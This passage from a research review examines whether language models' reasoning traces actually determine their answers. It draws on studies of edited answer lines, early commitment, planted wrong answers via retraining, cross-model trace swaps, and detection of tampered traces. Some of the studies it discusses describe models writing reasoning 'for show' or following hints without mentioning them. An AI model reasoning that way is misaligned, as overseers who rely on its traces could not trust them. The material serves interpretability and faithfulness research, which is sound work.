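(The 100% for Qwen 2.5-7B counts answers that have the planted number with the wrong sign. An exact match gives 30%, but none of the model's answers was correct under either rule.)

Within the Qwen 2.5 family and with the ordinary ending, the rate falls from 59% at 7 billion parameters to 6% at 14 billion and 1% at 32 billion. The largest model resisted the wrong line even on the 70 questions it couldn't answer from the question alone, following it once and answering correctly 93% of the time. It also answered every question correctly when the trace had no answer line. At this size, therefore, the steps above the line decide the answer, as the previous view holds.

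The decline is real, but some of Garcia's descriptions exaggerate it by starting from 100% at 7 billion parameters, measured with the stronger ending, and finishing at 1%, measured with the ordinary one. For Qwen 2.5-14B, the stronger ending gives a rate about three times as high as the ordinary ending, and Garcia didn't try the stronger one on the 32B model. Size isn't the only influence, since Phi-4 followed the ordinary ending five times as often as Qwen 2.5-14B did.

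Garcia found that Qwen 2.5-7B followed the wrong line in 90% of cases before instruction tuning and 59% after, so the tuning seems to reduce this tendency rather than cause it by teaching models to treat a final statement as authoritative. The models also aren't just copying the last number they see. On 150 commonsense questions with answers in words, such as "grateful", Qwen 2.5-3B followed the wrong line in 76% of cases and Qwen 2.5-7B in 66%.

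### Settling on an answer before the trace ends

Unedited traces provide a different kind of evidence against the influence of reasoning on the answer. If a model's answer is already fixed partway through a trace, the rest of the trace can't have produced it.

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, cut traces after each sentence, made the model answer, and recorded its confidence. They defined the commitment boundary as the sentence that raised confidence most. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest, so confidence tended to rise abruptly. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the trace in gpt-oss-20b, depending on the set of questions, and often after only 13% to 23% in a 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model.

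They then altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces for AIME problems. The entries below show how often the answer stayed the same.

| Share of numbers altered | Before the boundary (%) | After the boundary (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61 | 95 |
| 50% | 27 | 72 |

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the text after the boundary has little to no influence. "Little" seems right for light damage, but heavier damage to the later text changed 28% of the answers. The two columns also differ in more than position, because when they altered the early numbers, they cut off everything after the boundary, which left no later step to correct the error.

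Even when an answer is settled early, the trace may already have stated it. Traces often state an answer and then check it, so the boundary may in many cases be the sentence that first gives the answer. That would fit the view that the stated answer decides, even though the statement comes before the last line.

In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested whether models settle on an answer before they state it, by comparing what a model would answer with what its text had revealed so far. They used DeepSeek-R1 (671 billion parameters) and gpt-oss-120b. At each point in a trace, they predicted the final answer in three ways: with a probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations), by forcing the model to answer, and by asking another language model to read the text so far and name the answer if it could.

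On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly require recall, the probe and the forced answers were far more accurate than the reader from the start. In 215 of 522 DeepSeek-R1 traces, the probe was at least 90% confident throughout. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods began near chance and improved together, although gpt-oss-120b still showed some gap. Boppana and colleagues conclude that models write out reasoning for show on easy questions but actually reason on hard ones. The easy cases pose a problem for both views considered so far, because if the model has its answer before the trace begins, neither the reasoning nor the answer line is the source.

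Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven sets of questions. At every step, they estimated the probability of the correct answer from the model's internal state and checked whether the text had already given that answer. The estimate and the text agreed on 61.9% of steps. Of the mismatches, 58.0% were in a category where the estimate had stopped changing while the trace went on. Replacing the text of such steps changed accuracy by only 0.2 points, which is good evidence that the final answer didn't depend on them. The 58.0% is a rough figure because a step can count in several categories at once. The estimate also tracks the correct answer, not the model's own, so it can't show when a model settles on a mistake.

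Two smaller results do cover mistakes. In *The Image Still Has a Say* (2026), Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered multiple-choice questions about images, and 33.8% of its wrong answers were settled by the middle of the trace, with the rest settled later. In *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-4B simple yes-or-no questions, such as whether a sum is even. The model's preference became stable 17 to 31 tokens before it stated the verdict, whether the verdict was right or wrong. But these replies reached the verdict after only about 37 to 54 tokens, so the lead may be little more than the gap between finishing the sum and stating the result.

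Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, found the opposite with addition problems. He took traces from three successive training stages of Olmo-3, a 7-billion-parameter model, and forced an answer after each step. He counted an answer as settled only if it was correct at that point and at every later one. Halfway through the trace, no pairing of trace source and answering model had more than 18.8% of answers settled. At 80% of the trace, the highest figure was 44.4%.

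Dalton's criterion is strict, since a model that settles firmly on a wrong answer never meets it. The more important finding is that the models could often answer correctly before the trace began, lost that ability after the first few steps, and regained it near the end. A model interrupted mid-calculation and asked for an answer probably tends to give an intermediate number. Scalena and colleagues wouldn't have seen this pattern, because they discarded the traces for every question the model could answer correctly without one. Dalton also warns that an answer can be readable in a model's activations even if the model hasn't settled on it, which applies to probes like those Boppana and colleagues used.

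### Small models and finished text

Those who credit the reasoning instead can reply that the strongest evidence that the stated answer decides comes from small models reading text that is already complete. Model size is a fair objection to Garcia's results, which stop at 32 billion parameters and weaken before that size. In *Process or Result?*, Cui, Hooi and colleagues (2025) saw larger reasoning models adopt an altered result instead of following the correct steps, but on very few problems.

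Model size is a weaker objection to the evidence on early commitment. Boppana and colleagues compared DeepSeek-R1 with four smaller models trained on its output. On MMLU-Redux, the probe predicted the final answer from the start of the trace more accurately for DeepSeek-R1 than for the smaller models. Larger models seem to follow a wrong answer line less often, but on easy questions their final answer can be predicted earlier.

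Garcia's own data also support the point about finished text. Garcia stopped Qwen 2.5-3B after each step as it wrote its solutions and asked for the answer. The model was right 2% of the time after one step, 14% after two and 27% after three, compared with 56% when it could finish. Of the problems it eventually got right, it could answer only 3.5% after the first step; for Qwen 2.5-7B, the figure was 4.1%. These models build up an answer as they write, even though they often disregard the same kind of steps when they read them above a wrong line.

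Who wrote the steps doesn't explain this difference. Garcia took 147 problems that Qwen 2.5-3B had solved correctly, added a wrong line to the model's steps, and had the model read them back. It followed the wrong line in 69% of cases, about the same as the 63% for solutions it hadn't written. But the model was still reading the last line, whereas in an ordinary run it would have written that line itself, usually in agreement with its steps. The conflict tests therefore show how a model handles a contradiction that it may seldom produce and that a more capable model might recognise as an edit.

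Dalton tests whether a trace has to state an answer to influence the model's answer. The test used ten addition problems that both the earliest and the final of the three Olmo-3 versions could solve without a trace. On each, the earliest version had also written a trace that led to a wrong answer. Dalton gave both versions that trace, cut off just before the final answer. The early version reproduced the wrong answer on all ten problems, and the final version on seven. By the cutoff, the steps may have worked out every digit, so the models perhaps only had to put them together. Even so, an error in the reasoning can carry over to the answer without the trace stating that answer.

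Dalton also had each version answer all 100 problems using its own traces and the other version's. Replacing the early version's traces with the final version's raised accuracy by 7 points when the early version answered and by 4 points when the final version answered. The interaction is −3 points, with a 95% interval from −8 to 1. Accuracy was between 89% and 96% in all four conditions, which leaves little room for an interaction to appear.

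## The view that the pairing decides

The first two views attribute the answer to something in the trace, either the reasoning or the line that states the answer. A third view is that some behaviours occur only when a particular model answers from a particular trace. In the invented investment table, for example, model A recommends the risky investment only when it answers from its own trace.

There is some reason to expect this. The reinforcement learning that produced DeepSeek-R1-Zero rewarded only the final answer and the format, and the model learned to write traces and to answer from them at the same time. The reward did not depend on whether other models could use the traces, so a model trained this way could come to depend on wording that only it has learned to use.

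The most extreme version of this view is that only matched pairs show a behaviour. A milder version is that matched pairs, or pairs from the same model family, do somewhat better than their separate strengths predict.

### A cue in the trace and a wrong answer in memory

*Reasoning or Retrieval?* pushes models toward wrong answers in two ways and then combines them. The first adds a misleading cue to a model's own trace for a question, such as a remark that a reliable expert suggests answer B. The second fine-tunes the model to associate the question with the wrong answer that the original model rated most likely. This gives two versions of the trace (with and without the cue) and two versions of the answering model (original and retrained). In the combined test, the cue and the retraining point either to the same wrong answer or to different ones.

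The cue's success rate is the share of questions on which the model switches to the answer in the cue. The retraining's success rate is the share on which the model gives the answer it was retrained to give. The study covers eleven models with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters. It classifies five as distilled, meaning they learned to reason from DeepSeek-R1's output, and six as trained by reinforcement learning. It tested each model only on questions the model had originally answered correctly, drawn from four multiple-choice sets (MMLU, ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge and GPQA).

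Both methods worked at least some of the time in every setting. Both worked less often on mathematics and logic than on other subjects, in larger models than in smaller ones, and in models trained by reinforcement learning than in distilled ones. The study concludes that reasoning dominates more where the methods worked less often. But a low success rate for the cue is ambiguous, because a model that ignored its trace altogether would also resist the cue.

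The comparison of training methods also mixes different model families, so training the same model further gives a cleaner comparison. The table shows how often two distilled models followed the cue and how often they followed the retraining when these pointed to different wrong answers.

| Model | Followed the cue (%) | Followed the retraining (%) |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 37.8 | 38.1 |
| R1-Llama-8B after reinforcement learning | 25.9 | 26.2 |
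| R1-Qwen-7B | 76.2 | 5.9 |
| R1-Qwen-7B after reinforcement learning | 35.6 | 23.1 |

Reinforcement learning made R1-Llama-8B more resistant to both influences, but it made R1-Qwen-7B about four times as likely to give the memorized wrong answer. The second result doesn't fit the claim that this kind of training weakens retrieval from memory. The study's own method, which alternates reinforcement learning with steps that make the model forget memorized answers, brought R1-Qwen-7B's two rates to 29.5% and 20.1%. The study reports a 60.4% cut in the combined rate, but the rate fell from 82.1% to 49.6%, a cut of 39.6%.

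### Testing the claim of synergy

When the cue and the retraining pointed to the same wrong answer, models gave that answer more often than under either influence alone. The study calls this synergy and interprets it as a model becoming more confident when both routes lead to the same answer. But two influences that only add up also produce a joint rate above either single rate, so showing synergy requires a joint rate higher than adding the separate effects would predict.

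The appendix has the figures needed for a comparison, from a test of four models on 400 free-form questions. The last two columns below are calculated from the published rates, assuming that the original model, given its own trace without a cue, almost never gives the wrong answer in question. This assumption is reasonable because the model had answered these questions correctly.

| Model | Cue only (%) | Retraining only (%) | Both (%) | Sum (%) | Independent action (%) |
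|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 56.3 | 32.0 | 65.2 | 88.3 | 70.3 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 64.2 | 29.2 | 77.2 | 93.4 | 74.7 |
| Phi4-mini | 35.2 | 9.5 | 43.1 | 44.7 | 41.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 17.9 | 14.5 | 34.0 | 32.4 | 29.8 |

Only Qwen3-8B's joint rate is above the sum, by 1.6 points with a standard error of about 3.5. The two distilled models fall short of the sum by 23 and 16 points, far more than chance would produce. Independent action fits much better. The joint rates differ from its predictions by −5.1, +2.5, +1.7 and +4.2 points, all less than two standard errors from zero. In log-odds, even Qwen3-8B's interaction would be negative if the original model gave the wrong answer less than 6.7% of the time.

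I wouldn't treat this as settled, because a proper 2×2 table would also need the retrained model reading the original model's trace without a cue. In the retraining-only test, the retrained model writes its own trace. In the combined test, it reads the original model's trace with the cue added.

That cell would probably have a lower rate than the published one, because the original trace supports the right answer, while a retrained model's trace often supports the wrong one. For example, R1-Qwen-7B correctly placed the Krebs cycle in the mitochondrial matrix before retraining, but afterwards it wrote a trace in support of the intermembrane space. If the rate in the missing cell were zero, the four interactions would be between +8 and +16 points, so the published figures don't even determine their sign.

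The tests with different targets allow a better comparison because the retrained model also reads the original trace with a cue in those tests. If the model follows either the cue or its memory on each question, the rate at which it gives the indicated answer when both point to the same one should equal the sum of the rates at which it follows each when they point to different answers. If agreement between the cue and memory has an additional effect, the rate should be higher than that sum.

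| Model | Same answer (%) | Different answers: cue + retraining (%) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Llama-8B | 65.2 | 45.8 + 18.1 = 63.9 | +1.3 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 77.2 | 12.1 + 55.2 = 67.3 | +9.9 |
| Phi4-mini | 43.1 | 34.5 + 18.5 = 53.0 | −9.9 |
| Qwen3-8B | 34.0 | 27.7 + 9.3 = 37.0 | −3.0 |

The standard errors are between 3 and 4 points. Agreement seems to help in R1-Qwen-7B and to do the opposite in Phi4-mini, and the average difference is close to zero. (R1-Qwen-7B's separate rates of 12.1% and 55.2% are roughly the reverse of its other results, so the study may have swapped them, but that wouldn't change their sum.)

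Qwen3-8B shows a sign of a different interaction. The cue succeeded 17.9% of the time with the original model but 27.7% of the time with the version retrained toward a different wrong answer. Perhaps retraining weakened the model's preference for the right answer and made it easier to steer toward any other. The effect of the trace would then depend on the answering model, but not because the two agree. In R1-Llama-8B, however, the cue's success rate fell from 56.3% to 45.8% after retraining.

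A check on the retraining further supports the idea that a behaviour can depend on a combination. When models had to answer without a trace, they gave the retrained answer on 87.5% to 97.5% of questions, depending on the subject. On the free-form questions, where they wrote a trace first, they gave it on 9.5% to 32.0%. So the retraining seems to have a large effect mainly when there is no trace.

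This comparison is rough because the questions differ. The original model may also have given many of the same wrong answers without a trace, since it got only 26.1% of questions right without one in a related test. A further check with reworded questions adds little because its eleven success rates are identical to those of the first check, and a rate such as 97.5% is impossible with the 50 questions per subject that the study describes.

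### Pairs from the same family

A trace might also work better for a model that resembles the model that wrote it. *CoT-X* (2025) tested this with four DeepSeek-R1 models and four Qwen3 models, ranging from 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. Each model wrote traces for itself and the other seven, making 64 pairs. The questions were 7,501 multiple-choice items from Japanese medical licensing exams. Because the aim was to save computation, the experimenters shortened each trace to between 64 and 1,024 tokens before giving it to the answering model, either by cutting it off at the limit or by having Qwen3-32B summarize it.

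Same-family pairs did better than cross-family pairs "by up to 10%", but the study gives neither an average nor an interval for the difference. Accuracy was above 70% for most pairs in which a Qwen3 model read a DeepSeek-R1 trace, but around 65% when a DeepSeek-R1 model read a Qwen3 trace. The study suggests that DeepSeek-R1's traces are easier for other models to interpret.

A simpler explanation is that Qwen3 models are better at answering these questions. With their own full traces, DeepSeek-R1-7B got 23.2% of the Japanese questions right and Qwen3-32B got 80.4%, and Qwen3-8B beat DeepSeek-R1-7B by more than 40 points. An invented table shows how such differences can look like an effect of pairing.

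| | Family A answers | Family B answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Trace from family A** | 50 | 70 |
| **Trace from family B** | 60 | 80 |

The interaction is 50 + 80 − 70 − 60 = 0. The best cell is a same-family pair because family B both writes better traces and answers better. The two cross-family cells differ by 10 points because changing the answering family has a larger effect than changing the family that writes the trace. In a 2×2 table, this difference does not depend on the interaction. If models understood traces from their own family better, and both same-family cells rose by 5 points, the interaction would be 10, but the cross-family cells would still differ by 10 points.

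With all 64 rates, separating the two explanations would take three steps. The first is to remove the eight pairs in which a model is given its own trace, because a model might do well with its own traces but not with those of other models in its family. This leaves 24 same-family pairs and 32 cross-family pairs.

Subtracting the cross-family average from the same-family average then cancels differences in general ability, because every model still has the same weight in both groups, as a writer and as an answerer.

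The remaining possibility is Tukey's pattern, in which good traces help strong answering models most. The range of model sizes helps distinguish this from a family effect. Tukey's pattern predicts unusually good results whenever a strong model answers from a strong model's trace, even across families, while a family effect predicts them only within families. A regression can include terms for both effects.

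Truncated traces are a fairer test of family than summarized ones, because Qwen3-32B wrote all the summaries. A Qwen3 model that read a summarized DeepSeek-R1 trace was therefore reading wording from its own family. According to *CoT-X*, summarizing improved on truncating by 5 to 10% more in cross-family pairs than in same-family ones. This fits the idea that the style of the model that wrote a trace can hinder the model that reads it.

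### Partial traces continued by another model

*Reasoning Relay* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports every cell of a smaller table. Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.1-70B wrote solutions to 5,000 high-school and college-level mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. A smaller model from each family, Gemma-3-1B or Llama-3.1-8B, then continued from a partial solution. The cuts came where the cumulative log-probability reached 25%, 50% or 75% of the solution's total, so low-probability passages counted for more than their length. The interaction in the last column, calculated from the published accuracies, is positive when same-family pairs do better than the main effects predict.

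| Cut | Gemma trace, Gemma continues (%) | Gemma trace, Llama continues (%) | Llama trace, Gemma continues (%) | Llama trace, Llama continues (%) | Interaction (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 41.76 | 43.60 | 36.16 | 42.18 | +4.2 |
| 50% | 49.86 | 53.24 | 38.50 | 46.26 | +4.4 |
| 75% | 55.26 | 63.80 | 41.98 | 50.06 | −0.5 |

The standard error of each interaction is about 1.4 points if the cells are independent. The first two interactions are therefore three standard errors from zero, which is decent evidence that the combination matters somewhat. The average advantage of a same-family pair is half the interaction, or about two points.

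Lu and colleagues go much further and conclude that family alignment plays a decisive role. But their most accurate pair at every cut was a cross-family one, with Llama continuing Gemma's trace. Both smaller models did better with Gemma's traces, probably because Gemma-3-4B was the better solver (68% of problems, against 61% for Llama-3.1-70B). At the 25% cut, using Gemma's trace instead of Llama's raised the smaller Gemma model's accuracy by 5.6 points and the smaller Llama model's by 1.4. The whole interaction is the difference between these gains, 4.2 points.

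Part of the case for this view rests on a measure of relative gain that doesn't seem to follow from the accuracies. The measure is +0.32 when Llama continues Gemma's trace from the 25% cut, but that pair solved 43.6% of the problems, fewer than either model solved alone.

By the last cut, the interaction had disappeared and the main effect of the trace had grown from 3.5 to 13.5 points. This makes sense if a longer trace leaves less for the second model to work out. In the exchange among seven models, the interaction on SNLI also mattered much more with partial traces than with complete ones.

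Complete traces leave little room for an effect of model family on AIME and MMLU-Pro. In the experiment by Cheng and colleagues, eight of the twelve pairs were cross-family and the other four combined two Qwen models. Assuming no answering model outscored its trace writer, the cross-family pairs scored on average at most 0.3 points below the writers on AIME and 0.7 on MMLU-Pro, even if the Qwen pairs had no gap. The same calculation allows a gap of up to 5.4 points on ZebraLogic, so family could still have an effect there.

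Two models can also take turns writing a single trace. In *Allspark* (2026), a small teacher model alternates with a larger student from another family, either Nemotron-3-Ultra or Kimi-K2.6. The program passes the trace between them as plain text, re-encoding it for each model and placing it in that model's private reasoning channel. Each condition has 288 attempts at the same 96 tasks, which is few for detecting an interaction. If success rates were near one half and the cells were independent, a four-cell experiment of this size would estimate the interaction with a standard error between 6 points (if repeated attempts at a task were unrelated) and 10 points (if they always gave the same result).

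### Judges as readers

Researchers can also test the view on assembled text, by showing a judge or a human rater model A's trace above model B's answer. A single search found no experiments that did this and reported results for each combination of trace and answer, though some may exist.

The closest study, by Tu and colleagues, adds or removes an answer's own trace. It shows that a trace's effect can depend on which judge reads it, but it can't show whether the trace and answer need to match. The table gives the percentage of answers each judge accepted for 500 factual questions, of which Qwen3-8B had answered 23.2% correctly.

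| Judge | Answer only (%) | Answer and trace (%) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 57.8 | 88.0 | +30.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.8 | 93.2 | +13.4 |
| GPT-4o | 44.0 | 41.2 | −2.8 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 55.8 | 35.4 | −20.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 43.0 | 18.8 | −24.2 |

The interaction between Qwen3-8B and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is 54 points, with a standard error of about 4. It is a crossover, and traces make almost no difference to acceptance when averaged over the five judges.

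The traces made Claude Sonnet 4.5 a stricter judge more than they helped it tell right answers from wrong ones. Its acceptance of wrong answers fell from 29% to 8%, but its acceptance of correct answers also fell, from 91% to 56%. Its overall accuracy still rose, from 75.8% to 84.0%, because more than three quarters of the answers were wrong. Tu and colleagues take this rise as a sign that the stronger judges use the traces selectively, but if half the answers had been correct, the same acceptance rates would have lowered its accuracy from 81% to 74%.

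Small changes to a trace can also change the verdict on an unchanged answer. On another sample of questions, GPT-4o accepted 48.6% of answers with their ordinary traces. Acceptance fell to 18.4% when Tu and colleagues inserted four true but irrelevant statements at the start of the trace, and to 39.2% when they inserted them at the end. Llama-3.1-8B's acceptance rate changed little, from 97.2% with the ordinary traces to at least 92.8% with the insertions.

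Tu and colleagues also had three Qwen3 models judge one another's work, giving a complete 3×3 table of writers and judges. When the judges could see the traces, they accepted 72.2% of their own answers and 72.9% of the other two models' answers. The difference is −0.8 points before rounding, which gives no sign that these models favour their own reasoning. However, all three belong to one family, so the others' traces may be as familiar to each model as its own.

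A version with swapped traces would need to rule out the possibility that judges only check whether the trace and the answer agree. One solution is to analyse separately the questions on which A and B gave the same answer. On those questions, the trace's conclusion still matches the answer after the swap, so any remaining interaction must come from something else.

### What a matched-pair-only result needs

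If only a matched pair shows a behaviour, the interaction is easy to detect. For example, if the true rate is 20% in one matched cell and nearly zero in the other three, about 30 questions per cell would give an 80% chance of detecting the interaction.

It takes more data to show that the other cells are at the baseline. If a behaviour never occurs in 300 independent answers, the true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or about 10% with only 30 answers. The experimenter should report all the cells with their counts, and give an upper limit on the rate for any cell described as empty. The traces must also be the same in both columns, a requirement that the combined test of cues and retraining does not meet.

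The contrast also needs its own confidence interval, computed by resampling whole questions with a bootstrap. A significant result in the matched cell and insignificant results in the others aren't enough to show an interaction.

Two models aren't enough to rule out Tukey's pattern, so the result should hold for several. With five or six models that can each show the behaviour, the pairing view predicts that the whole diagonal will stand out.

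Finally, the experimenter should check that the answering models use other models' traces at all, for instance by measuring whether those traces change their accuracy on ordinary questions. If a model ignores inserted text it didn't write, the mismatched cells will be empty whatever the traces contain.

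## Whether mismatched pairs are fair comparisons

All the evidence about pairing depends on mismatched pairs, which are open to an obvious objection. No model would have produced such a pair on its own. If a behaviour is common in matched pairs and absent from mismatched ones, the reader may simply have noticed the join and stopped relying on the trace. The interaction would then measure incoherence, when it is supposed to measure a joint effect of the trace and the answering model. ("Noticing" here means any change in how a model processes the text, whether or not its output mentions anything odd.)

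Suppose noticing the mismatch lowers the rate by c points in both mismatched cells. The interaction subtracts both of those cells, so it grows by 2c. The main effects stay the same, because each adds one mismatched cell and subtracts the other. In the earlier additive example, the rates were 70, 40, 40 and 10. If c is 10, they become 70, 30, 30 and 10. Both main effects are still 30 points, but the interaction rises from 0 to 20.

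How much of a mismatch the model could detect depends on the design. With crossed versions, the experimenter creates contradictions on purpose, such as a wrong answer line below correct steps. With assembled text, the trace may support one answer but be followed by another. In a supplied-trace swap, the trace is usually coherent and the answering model writes an answer that fits it, so the model could detect only that the wording or reasoning differs from what it would have written.

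### Altering one step of an addition

Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026) provide the best evidence for the objection in *Schrödinger's CoT*. They had gpt-oss-20b add three-digit numbers, a task easy enough that the model may not need its trace. They prepared 256 traces in the model's usual format, identical except for the numbers. To add 435 to 111, the trace works through 111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541 and 541 + 5 = 546, and then restates the sum twice. Kang and colleagues changed a digit in one number and checked whether the next number changed to match. If the second step starts with 611 instead of 511, a model that relies on that number should continue with 641.

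The model followed the alteration an average of 39.3% of the time across five steps. Even when it only had to copy the finished sum, it copied the altered version about half the time.

They also let the model continue freely after an error. It openly corrected the error in 73.3% of the 60 traces they labelled by hand, and in 66.6% of all 3,072 traces as labelled by a language model. It carried the error through to a wrong answer in only 3.3% of the hand-labelled traces and 11.7% of the full set. In the remaining traces, it reached the right answer without first acknowledging the error, either by adding a step that compensated for it or by stating a sum that didn't follow from the steps.

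Two further experiments tested whether the alteration changes how the model works. Kang and colleagues left the number in the text unchanged and replaced the model's internal activations for it at just one of the layers that process it in turn, using activations from a different addition. For the second step of the sum, replacements in layers 5 to 19 mostly changed the next number, while earlier and later ones mostly didn't. They infer that the early layers check the number against the rest of the trace, so a change made after that check goes undetected. Alternatively, activations in the middle layers may already contain information from the rest of the other addition, so replacing them transfers more than one changed digit.

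The second experiment is more direct. Attention weights determine how much each token draws on every earlier token. Kang and colleagues recorded these weights on 20 other additions, with and without an altered number, then forced the model to use them while it read the altered traces. These are the results for the same step.

| Attention weights | Followed the altered number (%) |
|---|---|
| Free to adjust | 21.1 |
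| Taken from altered traces | 14.7 |
| Taken from unaltered traces | 73.3 |

Borrowing weights doesn't raise the rate by itself, since weights from altered traces lowered it. The model therefore seems to rely heavily on this number in an ordinary run and much less once someone has changed it. An experimenter who only edited the text would conclude that the number hardly matters. The pattern doesn't hold for the first restatement of the sum, where both sets of borrowed weights made the model follow the alteration less often. Kang and colleagues suspect that the borrowing itself does some damage.

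Their appendix suggests what triggers the change. The number 511 appears twice in a row, as the result of the first step and the start of the second. The table shows how often the next number matched an alteration to one or both copies. The value in the top left cell is an assumption, because an unaltered trace should almost never lead to the altered sum.

| | Second copy unaltered | Second copy altered |
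|---|---|---|
| **First copy unaltered** | about 0 | 21.1 |
| **First copy altered** | 9.4 | 100 |

The interaction is 100 + 0 − 21.1 − 9.4 = 69.5 points, and none of it depends on which model wrote what. The two copies agree in the diagonal cells and contradict each other in the other two, so incoherence can produce a very large interaction.

But the same table also limits the objection. When both copies are altered, the trace contains the false sum 111 + 400 = 611, and the model followed it every time. So the model disregards a number that conflicts with its neighbour, rather than altered text in general. A complete trace from another model will usually have few such conflicts, so these results apply more to edited traces, including those with a wrong answer line, than to swaps of whole traces.

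### Whether models notice text they didn't write

In *Can Reasoning Models Detect Changes to their Chains of Thought?*, Napa, Singh and colleagues (2026) altered half of the traces they put into four open reasoning models, then asked the models whether anyone had modified the trace. Although the models were warned that this was possible, their accuracy was only modestly above the 50% expected from guessing, and often not significantly so. This was true even when they replaced the whole trace with another model's, the change most like a swap. In early tests without the warning, accuracy was at chance.

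The models located obvious intrusions more often than subtle changes. When told that their trace contained an extra sentence, they located it in 42.5% to 89.5% of cases on MMLU-Pro; the sentence was about the Amazon rainforest. They located a paraphrased or deleted step only a few percent of the time.

The models were also no better at detecting changes to their own traces than to other models' traces. Napa and colleagues conclude that self-awareness plays no role. However, with 200 MMLU-Pro questions per condition, the test could miss a difference of several points. The prompt also told the model when another model had written the trace, so the test measures whether a model detects edits and provides little evidence of whether it recognises its own traces.

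Direct tests of whether models recognise their own text give mixed results. *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?* (2026) asked 25 models who had written a message in a conversation. Seven met its criterion by answering "you" at least 10 percentage points more often for their own messages than for the user's or the system's. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (2026) points out that models are more likely to claim text they judge to be of higher quality. A strong model compared with weaker ones could therefore appear to recognise itself.

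For swap experiments, it matters more whether noticing inserted text changes what a model does. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, measured both noticing and behaviour. They used harmless choices, such as indie or blockbuster games, on which a model had given the same preference across seven wordings of the question. They inserted text that favoured the other option and counted how often the model returned to its usual preference, which they call resistance. They then asked the model whether all of its earlier text was its own.

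Claude Opus 4.5 detected 34% of the inserts written as reasoning, 35% of those written as the start of an answer, and 9% of those written as an earlier reply. It never flagged its own unaltered text. But outsiders can't edit this model's actual traces, so the inserted reasoning was in the visible reply, between thinking tags. In a follow-up, 97% of the model's explanations for detecting inserted reasoning mentioned an unusual structure, mainly those tags, so the detection rate for real traces could be quite different.

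Wang and colleagues also independently varied two features of the inserts. The text argued either for or against the model's preference, and it was either in the model's own words or paraphrased by another model. For Opus 4.5, another model's paraphrase multiplied the odds of detection by about 4.7, and an opposing argument multiplied them by about 1.7. An opposing argument multiplied the odds of resistance by about 32, while paraphrasing had no clear effect on resistance in the main analysis.

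This is good evidence against the simplest version of the objection, because the feature that most exposed the insert as foreign did little to make the model disregard it. However, the evidence comes from short texts about trivial preferences. The effect of foreign wording on resistance also averaged close to zero across the eight models tested, but individual effects went in both directions. For example, with inserted answer openings, a paraphrase made Gemini 3 Flash 21 points less likely to resist.

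A model can also react to a mismatch without reporting it. Cetoli (2026), in *Sleight of Word Benchmark*, replaced every "the" in the answers of 19 models with an odd word, such as "scarf", while the models were still writing. Fewer than 0.1% of the replies mentioned that a word had been replaced, but the next few tokens were less predictable for every model than in a normal answer. Strange text always makes the next tokens somewhat harder to predict, so this is weak evidence that the models recognized the tampering. The result does show that an effect can't be ruled out just because a model doesn't mention it.

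*From Simulation to Enaction* (G. and Lindsey, 2026) provides a better comparison. It had five models read their own and one another's answers to the same 20 prompts, and measured the entropy of each model's predictions, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Every model had its lowest entropy on its own text. This is an interaction, because if the effects of writer and reader were additive, all five readers would have had their lowest entropy on the same writer's text. The advantage for a model's own text was about zero in models with about 2 billion parameters and 0.1 to 0.4 nats (a unit of entropy) in those with about 70 billion.

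They also found that Llama-3.1-70B judges whether someone prefilled its answer by comparing the text with an intention it formed while reading the prompt. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar check. In Llama, this comparison didn't use the internal signals for surprise and entropy, so asking a model whether it noticed a swap is a poor test of whether the swap affected its predictions.

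So large models do process foreign text somewhat differently, but this doesn't always change their answers. On AIME and MMLU-Pro, weaker models that answered from the trace writers' complete traces scored nearly as well as the writers themselves, which rules out a large general penalty for foreign traces. But copying a stated answer is a robust behaviour, and foreign text might still disrupt less robust ones.

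### Splitting the matched-pair advantage

To measure the effect of combining a reasoning trace and an answer that weren't written together, an experimenter can swap text between two runs of the same model. This removes differences between models in style, knowledge and training.

In the supplied-trace form, this control does nothing if both runs use the same prompt. A language model keeps no memory of a run apart from its text, so when it answers from a trace it wrote in another run, the trace and answer are a matched pair. The control works only if the experimenter joins text from different runs, for example by putting one run's trace above another run's finished answer, or by joining the first half of one trace to the second half of another.

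The runs can also differ in their prompts. *Thought Branches* (Macar, Bogdan and colleagues, 2025) took traces in which a model had followed a hint without mentioning it and moved them to the same question without the hint, much as Linzmayer and Elhadad did with misleading cues. As the model received more of a trace, it usually became gradually more likely to give the hinted answer, so the change of prompt didn't make it reject the trace.

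The table below is an invented example that uses text assembled from traces and answers. A judge sees answers from models A and B, each below a trace from the same run, another run of the same model, or the other model. The figures are the percentage of answers the judge accepts.

| | Same run | Same model, another run | Other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer from A** | 72 | 59 | 46 |
| **Answer from B** | 60 | 49 | 38 |
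| **Average** | 66 | 54 | 42 |

The matched-pair advantage is 24 points (66 − 42). Of these, 12 points (66 − 54) are due to coherence, because the model is the same and only the run differs. The other 12 points (54 − 42) are due to the source. Averaging over both models' answers is necessary because using A's answers alone would mix the effect of the source with any difference in quality between A's and B's traces.

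The interaction splits in the same way. It is 72 + 60 − 46 − 38 = 48 points when the diagonal uses same-run pairs and 59 + 49 − 46 − 38 = 24 points when it uses pairs from different runs, so half of the original interaction came from coherence.

With 300 questions per cell and independent cells, each 12-point part has a standard error of just under 3 points. Both parts use the middle column, so if its average is too high by chance, the coherence part will be too small and the source part too large by the same amount.

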